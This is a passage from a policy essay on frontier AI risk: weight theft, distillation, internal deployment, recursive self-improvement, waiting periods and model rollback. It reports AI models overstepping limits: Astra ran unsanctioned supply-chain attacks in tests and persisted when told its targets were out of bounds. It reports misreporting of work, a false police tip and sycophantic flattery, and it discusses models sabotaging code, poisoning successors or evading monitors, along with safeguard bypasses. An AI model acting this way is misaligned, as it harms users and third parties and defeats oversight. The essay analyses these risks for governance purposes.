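Mathur reports that, besides setting up its restricted clusters, Anthropic is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, partly with Claude's help, and plans to move more research into similarly secure environments. By November 2026 it had fixed 18,000 security issues across its internal systems, though we can't tell from that total how many could have exposed the weights. Still, Anthropic found them about 18 months after it adopted its security standard, so having a standard is weak evidence that a company's systems are secure. OpenAI's attacks on its own training environment support the same conclusion, but neither company's findings are enough to place it on RAND's scale.

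The public also cannot check when the work is finished. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to end the delay. Embedded evaluators could help. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. Each additional person with access is also a potential insider threat, so evaluators should use the same restricted software as everyone else.

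In June, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers protect their whole development environment, publish an outline of their security programme, give a government agency the details on request and test their defences regularly. It would be useful to also require them to declare their level on RAND's security scale. The public would learn much more from that level than from a count of fixed flaws, and publishing it would give an attacker little help.

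### Distillation

A competitor can copy part of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that critics consider distillation legitimate and useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses the term "distillation attacks" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to distill models without permission, often through networks of fraudulent accounts.

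Distillation leaks some of a model's abilities. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Amodei says it cannot give China capabilities equal to America's but can bring it within a few months. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, distilled the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model to date for cyberattacks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If Anthropic is right, anyone can now download weights that contain some of the abilities of models whose own weights were never released.

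Anthropic's main defence is to protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which is the most valuable material for distillers. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The company estimates that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Collecting what used to take a month would take ten months after a 90% cut and more than eight years after a 99% cut. In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of major Chinese ones. A 99% cut could therefore delay a distiller for much longer than that lead, while a 90% cut might not.

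These are Anthropic's own early figures, and its estimate could miss undetected campaigns. Distillers can also turn to another company's model, and Anthropic cannot take back the answers they already have. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue because of the defence. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use.

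The risk of theft begins with the first useful snapshot of the weights, whereas outsiders can distil a model only once they can use it. Research ideas can leak even before there are weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques for building better models exist in code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them.

### How likely is theft?

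In 2024 RAND counted only one publicly known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model that leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model that leaked by January 2024. Meta had given its model to selected researchers and Mistral had shared its own with early customers, so neither case shows that a state can break into a well-defended company.

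The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Most advanced intruders also go undetected for years. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* uses the F-35 fighter as an example of what a motivated state can steal. A leading state could probably steal weights from a company below SL4 if it tried hard enough, but nobody outside government can say how many have tried.

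A thief may gain fairly little. By Amodei's figures, a stolen American model would save a leading Chinese developer about six to 12 months. Criminals could instead use open-weight models, which the UK AI Security Institute found to be only a few months behind frontier models in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder. Much of the harm from theft would therefore come in the months before an open model catches up. But defenders need those months to fix the flaws that the new model can find, and open models would fall further behind if companies stopped publishing the weights of such capable models.

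Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His argument depends on keeping model weights secure, since a state that can steal the leading model doesn't need to build its own. A company that justifies developing AI quickly by the need to stay ahead of China therefore has a particularly strong reason to protect its weights.

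### What a thief could do with a copy

A thief needs much less computing power to run a model than its developer needed to train it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At that price, $1 million would buy more than 200 billion tokens. The thief also has to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but RAND thinks they might infer this from the weights.

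If the model takes up two terabytes and each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, one running copy needs at least 20 chips, compared with the 100,000 in the earlier example of a training run. Many organisations could therefore afford to run a copy for a small group. Running thousands of agents at once could take a data centre, which few criminal groups have. A theft would give criminals a powerful tool, but only a state or a large company could use it on the scale of the original developer.

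Whether secret theft is as bad as publication depends on the danger. If the danger is a lone individual using the model to make a pathogen, publication gives every such person a copy, while theft by an intelligence agency may add little to the risk. With s = 0.25, waiting in the worked example is worth 5.25 even if theft is certain, slightly better than publishing.

If the concern is a state attack on hospitals or power grids, s could be 1 or more, because the attacker gets the model while defenders don't, and nobody knows to prepare for it. At s = 2, waiting is better than publishing only if the chance of theft is below about 13%. A secret copy can also spread further, because its holder may sell it or lose it to another thief. Theft is as irreversible as publication, but it gives far fewer people access to the model, at least at first.

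### What strict security costs

The highest security levels make research slower and less convenient. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models with one-way data links. Companies could build it now with proven technology, but it requires limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says these constraints limit its general use.

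Research is harder to protect than a finished service because researchers keep changing the model and the software around it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write requirements for the highest security level, therefore calls for standards that preserve productivity and that developers can update.

A developer can reduce the burden of security by applying the strictest controls to its most dangerous models and running most experiments on smaller ones. Anthropic follows this approach by keeping its most sensitive models on separate clusters. The approach works less well when results from small models don't carry over to large ones, and sudden jumps in ability at the frontier suggest that they sometimes won't.

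Some measures cost much less. A developer that saves a snapshot every day of a 90-day run ends up with about 90 copies to guard. If it keeps only the last 14 and one from each of the three months, it has 17. It can still go back to any of the last 14 days, and it loses extra training only if a problem began before then.

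## Use inside the company before release

Even if a developer has secured a model's weights against theft, it has to decide when its own staff may start using the model. Staff often start long before customers do. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. METR argued in a January 2025 post that tests timed to public release can come too late, because by then someone may have stolen the model or misused it internally, or the model may have caused harm on its own.

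*Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece in Observer, argues instead that laboratories should keep pushing the frontier and that strict checks belong before a model reaches the market, as with new drugs. This is sensible if the main danger is misuse by strangers, because a company knows its employees and can dismiss them. But other dangers are greater inside the company than outside it.

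### Why internal use can be riskier

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how a model's use inside a company differs from its use outside. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite its instructions, so one person could make it act harmfully, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

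Customers, journalists and rival companies notice when a released model misbehaves, and their complaints push the developer to fix it. Nobody outside the company sees what an internal model does unless the company tells them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from Apollo Research, also warns that insiders could use highly capable systems to gather power without outside checks.

The comparison with drugs also works against Observer's argument, because oversight of both drugs and nuclear power begins when people know least about the danger. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must give the US regulator their trial protocols and detailed results before and during testing, well before a drug goes on sale. Nuclear inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it arrives.

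### What remains after the model is switched off

Withdrawing a model from internal use is fairly easy because no customers depend on it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal deployment of a long-running model. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Withdrawal prevents the model from doing further work, but the company still has everything the model has already made.

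Most of the work a model does inside the company before release is writing code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If reviewers used to read every line and can read no faster today, they now read an eighth of the code. AI reviewers can help with the rest, but a reviewer built from the same model may miss the same mistakes. An insecure line is easy to remove once someone finds it, but a model sabotaging the code would try to hide what it had done.

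A flaw can also pass to the next model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could manipulate safety studies, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison its successors' training data. Successors now arrive quickly, and METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. If the first had a hidden flaw and helped to build the other two, discovering it in November would have been too late to protect either. The company would then have had to work out which data and code the flawed model had touched, and perhaps retrain both.

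Gains in capability are the hardest thing to reverse. If a model helps researchers find a training method that needs half the computation, the method remains after the model is deleted, and some of the researchers who know it will later work for competitors. This harm is hard to prevent because the method is also the benefit the company wanted.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the special case in which capability gains produce further gains. Let one unit of improvement in a model lead to r units in its successor through the help it gives researchers. If r stays the same, the total improvement over all later generations is:

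1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1

At r = 0.5 the total is 2, and at r = 0.9 it is 10. At r = 1 or more the sum has no limit, so the process would sustain itself until something else, such as a shortage of chips, held it back. A company can therefore get a great deal of help from AI without a self-sustaining loop, but a small increase in r raises the total much more when r is near 1.

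Nobody has measured r directly. The available figures describe how much AI contributes to research and how fast the models improve. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic rated this with its own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact share.

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Its main finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly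 twice as fast with help from AI*. If the contributions add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

Other measures give larger numbers. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An earlier METR note (2026) estimates researchers' output from the amount of merged code. It uses a standard economic model in which output is multiplied by the growth factor in code raised to the power β, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With eight times the code and β at 50%, output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as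 good as the old. Progress also depends on experiments, which need computing power, so one would expect models to improve more slowly than individual researchers speed up.

Even the 1.9 figure is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

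METR did not find a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant. According to CNA, METR judged that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Amodei agrees that models cannot yet build their successors alone, but thinks they may be able to "in the near future".

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi also notes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, so a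 regulator whose evidence began at release would have missed it.

### Tests, staged access and disclosure

A developer can reverse its decision to use a model internally only until the model starts contributing to code, data or research that will outlast it. Just before that point, the developer should test the version that staff will use, because testing a version that refuses harmful requests provides little evidence about a helpful-only one. The developer can then widen access in steps. A few researchers might first use the model in an isolated environment, then more staff might use it with a person approving each change, and only later might the model launch training runs. Each step produces evidence from real work before the model can affect its successor.

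Internal models also change without a formal release, as staff retrain them or connect them to new systems. Kwon and Casper argue that these changes soon make a single assessment out of date. The developer should therefore repeat its tests after any substantial change in the model or in what it can access.

An outside authority can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what the developer must disclose about the deployments. They propose questions in four areas:

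| Area | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | results on tests of AI research ability, and the share of internal computing that these models use |
| Use | the tasks, how long models work without human direction, and the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | monitoring, and whether testers have tried to make the model fool its monitors |
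| Governance | forbidden uses, who has access, and the planned response to worrying behaviour |

The share of training changes that an expert reviews is probably the most useful of these measures for an authority worried about sabotage. It is a single number, it bears directly on whether a flaw could reach the next model, and a drop would be an early sign that people were losing track of the work.

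Disclosure can also do harm. A competitor could learn that a new model exists, or see that a developer is shifting computing power to internal research and feel pressed to speed up its own research. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. To limit the burden, they propose that developers report test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Ninety days is long compared with Anthropic's recent pace, but the requirement to report at each major update makes up for that.

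### Evaluators inside the company

Written reports depend on what the company chooses to include, but embedded evaluators can compare them with what happens in practice. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* likens the arrangement Amodei wants written into law to bank supervision.

Earlier reviews show what outsiders can add. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed. METR also thought the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. Six months later METR found such an acceleration. Charnock and colleagues mention another case, in which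 a METR researcher attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities.

The evaluators' access still has limits. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have not delivered full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Giving evaluators access also does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In METR's investigation, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),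 saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

His reason is a good one for keeping the details from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping them from a government agency bound to secrecy. If the evaluator could give such an agency the full report, the public would still have to trust someone's judgement, but no longer only that of an organisation working at the company's invitation.

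### Waiting periods

Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to set a longer period of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, and a qualified agency could extend it.

Suppose research with the new model runs u times as fast as research with the old one. A wait of W days then delays the next model by:

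delay = W × (1 − 1/u)

This assumes that research goes on with the old model during the wait.

| Speed-up from the new model (u) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A wait therefore sets a developer back little when its new model is only slightly better than the last, and most when the loop is running fastest. This is an advantage over a fixed pause, which delays developers in both situations equally. The wait also limits how many generations of models can build on one another. If each model helps to make the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, but only four to six with the longer one.

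People should also learn something from the delay. If testers can run 10,000 attempts a day, they can run 140,000 in 14 days, about enough to catch behaviour as rare as Anthropic's breaches. With more computers, they could do the same work in a day or two. The argument for waiting 60 to 90 days is that more computers can't speed up some work, such as investigating a strange result, correcting it and checking that the correction lasts. Anthropic has not shown that its staff can do this in two weeks, and Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment that the company may lengthen.

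The rule has two gaps. The 14 days start when training ends, but Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos model was already widely used inside the company in the later stages of its development. Unless the rule also covers snapshots taken during training, staff could use a nearly finished model for capability research and lose access only when training ended. A developer could also split one large advance across several models, none of which counted as much more capable than the last.

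### Safety work, research and compliance

Anthropic's wait does not apply to safety and security research. Mynavi News reports that this work continues with models the company has confirmed to be safe for internal use. The exemption is well justified because researchers cannot study a model's alignment without using it, and a better model may find security flaws that the old one missed. Without access to the model, researchers would lose much of the information the wait is meant to produce. But a misaligned model could also do unusual damage in safety research by biasing the tests used to decide whether its successor is safe. The exemption should therefore lift only the ban on use and leave isolation, monitoring and human review in place.

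Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and capability work. The line is unclear even to honest people, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A rule could depend on how the work is used instead of why someone did it. If the company uses a result from the exempt period to make the next frontier model more capable, the wait should apply to that result.

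The boundary between research and internal deployment is just as unclear, and a company could call almost any use research. Charnock and colleagues avoid much of this problem by defining internal deployment based on the tasks a model does, such as writing training code, producing training data or evaluating other models. Their definition also covers publicly released models, because a model's work on a successor is no less sensitive after release.

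Outsiders could not verify any of this, because public information does not show when a training run ended or which model a researcher used the following week. An embedded evaluator could check both if the computing cluster logged each job, including the model it called and the project it belonged to. But the evaluator could not tell whether a researcher had taken an idea from the restricted model and tested it with an older one. The logs would still help detect large-scale use, because thousands of agents working on the next model would leave far more traces than one researcher.

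## Release as a hosted service and what rollback can undo

Hosted release gives a model far more users than internal use does, but the developer keeps the weights. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that the provider can therefore restrict access and monitor use.

The argument for lighter precaution with a hosted release is that the developer can see what people do with the model and can patch it, block particular users or abilities, or withdraw it. The public also benefits from the model while the developer gathers evidence from its use. In the worked example on publishing weights, hosting was worth 19 if withdrawal undid all the harm and 16 if a fifth of it remained, compared with 9 for waiting. The hosting figures depend on the developer withdrawing a dangerous model before it does most of its damage.

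### The parts of a rollback

The harm a hosted model does before and after withdrawal is roughly:

total harm = h × (time to detect + time to decide + time to execute) + R

Here h is the harm per day while people can use the model, counting only harm they could not have done just as easily with another model. R is the residual harm.

Some harm remains after a developer rolls back a hosted model. Customers keep the model's outputs, such as insecure code already running in their products. Anyone who learned from it how to do something dangerous still knows how. An agent may have deleted files or sent messages. If another developer has distilled a model from its answers, that model works without the original.

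Hosting lets a developer reduce some of this, because it can use its records to find and warn the customers who received the bad code. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it kept customer data for 30 days for a similar reason, to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. Thirty days may be too short for harms that come to light slowly. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July that went undetected for 72 days.

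The two cases below use invented numbers. In the first, a model update gives bad advice that does users 100 units of harm a day, and it would stay in use for 180 days if nobody intervened. In the second, the model gives one user the missing step for making a dangerous pathogen, and 120 days later the user carries out an attack that causes 1,000,000 units of harm. If the model stayed available, there would be a 2% chance of a second attack of the same size.

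| | Slow, visible harm | Rare, catastrophic harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detect | 3 days | 120 days |
| Time to decide and execute | 2 days | 2 days |
| Harm before withdrawal | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Residual harm | 50 | close to 0 |
| Expected harm with no withdrawal | 18,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Share of the harm that rollback removes | 97% | 2% |

Faster detection would help in the first case. In the second, the user would still have the instructions even if the developer noticed the conversation within an hour and banned him, so all the harm would be residual. Only the police could then prevent the attack. To prevent it, the developer would have had to stop the answer before it reached the user, which rollback cannot do.

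### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is close to the first case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised this by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the rollout began.

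OpenAI rolled back the update quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update endorsing harmful statements. Tuesday's rollback could not undo anything a user had done over the weekend because of such a reply.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the user data looked good, a decision it later called wrong. The updated model was too agreeable, partly because of a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A trial that measured whether users were pleased was unlikely to reveal this fault. OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the trial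 data look good.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from the model, including those employed by Anthropic. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

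The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If those findings are right, h was close to zero, and the suspension prevented almost no harm. But the selected partners lost a tool for defending their systems, and some US organisations among them regained access only after the government approved it on 26 June.

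Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. On the first day the government may not have known how far the bypass went, and a brief suspension to find out would have been reasonable. Eighteen days is harder to defend, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, already argued that other public models could do the same, and the government could have checked that claim quickly.

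The episode shows that withdrawing a model can take hours, while deciding whether the withdrawal was necessary takes weeks. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. Agreeing on such a scale in advance would speed up the decision. Finer controls would also help. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American customers could have kept the model.

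Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it flags harmless programming requests more often. Adding a filter is less disruptive than withdrawing the model if the problem is narrow enough for a filter to catch.

### Releasing to a few people first

Staged release reduces the harm done while the developer is deciding and acting. Suppose a developer recognises a problem after k incidents, and the model causes r incidents per user per day among n users. If deciding and executing take t days, the expected number of incidents is:

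incidents = k + r × n × t

Detection takes k incidents whatever the size of the release, though a smaller release takes longer to reach that number. The number of incidents after detection grows with the number of users. With k = 10, one incident per 100,000 users per day and t = 2 days, a trial with 100,000 users would reveal the problem after ten days and produce 12 incidents in total. A release to 100 million users would reveal it in about 15 minutes but produce 2,010 incidents.

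The formula assumes that people notice and report each incident. It also assumes that ten reports stand out as clearly among 100 million users as among 100,000, which is probably false. Both assumptions fail for GPT-4o's flattery, a fault that users liked.

A developer can also stage the release of a single ability. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives a reason for giving defenders such abilities early. It argues that AI currently gives them a temporary advantage, which they can use to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools.

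A small group limits misuse by outsiders, but the model itself may also act badly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before public release in simulated environments, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install. In some runs, Astra continued even after it was told that its targets were out of bounds.

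The Institute noted that Astra's awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, so the real rate could be quite different. But withdrawing the model would not remove the malicious code from anyone's computer. The testers with the fewest restrictions therefore need close monitoring, even if OpenAI trusts them all.

### Holding GPT-6.1 Astra back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

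Both faults would have made rollback less effective. Users' reports are one of the main ways a developer detects a problem, and a model that misreports its own work delays those reports. Actions outside the task add to the harm that remains after rollback. OpenAI was therefore right to act before release, since its own tests had already found the faults.

Not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra had a downside, because the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and preventing unauthorised behaviour. But customers did not lose anything they already had. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI also kept the base model and planned to find the cause of the problems and train the model further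 with RL that rewards the right behaviour. OpenAI gave up the last part of the model's training and less than two months of sales.

### When lighter precaution is justified

Being able to roll back a model justifies a lighter review before release if the developer would detect the harm quickly, the harm builds up slowly, an earlier version is ready, and someone has the authority to restore it. The GPT-4o update met these conditions, although better tests would have prevented the problem. Without an earlier version, the developer has to either keep serving a harmful model or withdraw it, and withdrawal is harder when customers depend on the service.

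A model that could help someone kill thousands of people fails the first two conditions, as does an agent that can take irreversible actions. Precaution then has to work before the model answers or acts, through testing before release, vetting of users and filters that block doubtful requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Users found this frustrating, but for this kind of harm, wrongly refusing a request does much less damage than wrongly answering one.

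One model can meet the conditions for release for some uses and fail them for others. The same model can give bad restaurant recommendations and produce working cyberattacks, so it makes sense to release its restaurant recommendations widely while restricting its ability to produce cyberattacks.

### Will developers use the power they hold?

One objection is that a company under commercial pressure won't withdraw a profitable model. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of having an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reports. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI says that pausing training hurt it competitively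 and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

Customers also resist restrictions. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic reversed hidden limits on Fable 5's abilities after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The secrecy deserved criticism, but the reversal shows how quickly a developer can give way to pressure.

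OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the strongest version of the objection is wrong. But both models' faults would have harmed OpenAI's customers, which gave it a commercial reason to act. It has much less reason to act when a customer uses a model to attack a stranger's computer, so commercial pressure is most likely to delay a rollback when the harm falls on people outside the service.

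The worked example can show how much this matters. Let u be the probability that the developer withdraws the model when the news is bad. With a fifth of the harm remaining after withdrawal, hosting is worth:

5 + 11u

Waiting is worth 9, and hosting is worth more than that if u is above 4/11 (about 36%). If half the harm remains after the model is withdrawn, u has to be above about 62%. A developer with a mediocre record can therefore still justify hosting a model whose harms are mostly reversible.

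The value of 9 for waiting also assumes that the developer responds to bad news by not publishing the weights. If it ignores bad news as often in that situation, waiting is worth only 14u − 5, which is always less than hosting. A developer that cannot resist commercial pressure is a poor judge both before and after release. Making it wait longer doesn't solve the problem unless someone else can make the decision.

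The Fable 5 order shows that an outside authority can get a model withdrawn within hours. It also shows how badly the process can work, since the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic wants any government that can block deployments to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A law granting this power could require the authority to state its evidence, and could make a suspension expire after a few days unless a review confirmed it.

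## How dependence makes a hosted model hard to withdraw

People's dependence on a hosted model can make it difficult for a developer or an authority to withdraw it. Users get used to the model's manner and learn which instructions work on it. Companies build products on it and drop the process it replaced, so their staff get out of practice at the old work. Government agencies connect it to their own systems, and investors value the developer on the revenue the model brings in. Collingridge described the same kind of entrenchment for the car, but with a hosted model it can happen within months.

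A developer has the technical power to withdraw a hosted model as long as it runs the service and nobody else has the weights. It also needs practical power, meaning that it can withdraw the model with consequences it is willing to accept and does not have to bring it back. Dependence on the model weakens the practical power but not the technical power.

The worked example on publishing weights shows how much this matters. A hosted model there had a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, and a fifth of the harm of 150 remained after withdrawal. Suppose that withdrawal also disrupts the people who rely on the model, at a cost of D. Hosting is then worth:

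16 − 0.1D

Waiting is worth 9, so hosting is better until D reaches 70, which is seven times the value of one period's use. Only heavy dependence is therefore a reason not to host a model at all.

Bearing only part of the harm distorts a developer's decision to withdraw a dangerous model. Suppose leaving the model running does 150 of harm and brings 10 of benefit, a net loss of 140, while withdrawing it does 30 of harm and causes disruption D. Withdrawal is then right if D is below 110. A developer that bears half the harm but all the disruption compares its own loss of 75 − 10 = 65 with 15 + D, and withdraws only if D is below 50. When D is between 50 and 110, the developer keeps running a model that it ought to withdraw.

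Dependence (D) is roughly the number of users multiplied by what each would lose by switching. Suppose each user spends an hour a month building up instructions, habits and connected tools that would not transfer to another model. After one month, 100,000 users would together lose 100,000 hours of work by switching. After a year, 10 million users would lose 120 million hours.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

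OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all", because the older models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5.

Some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest at the removal of GPT-4o, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman promised the next day to restore the model for paying subscribers, and by 12 August all of them had it back. In a post that Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry*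 (2025) reproduces, he said that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work was a mistake. OpenAI had faced no comparable protest when it withdrew the flattering update in April 2025, only a few days after releasing it.

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI went ahead.

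If ChatGPT still had at least the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025, 0.1% of them would be at least 500,000 people. The percentage also makes dependence look rarer than it was, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o after its return. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

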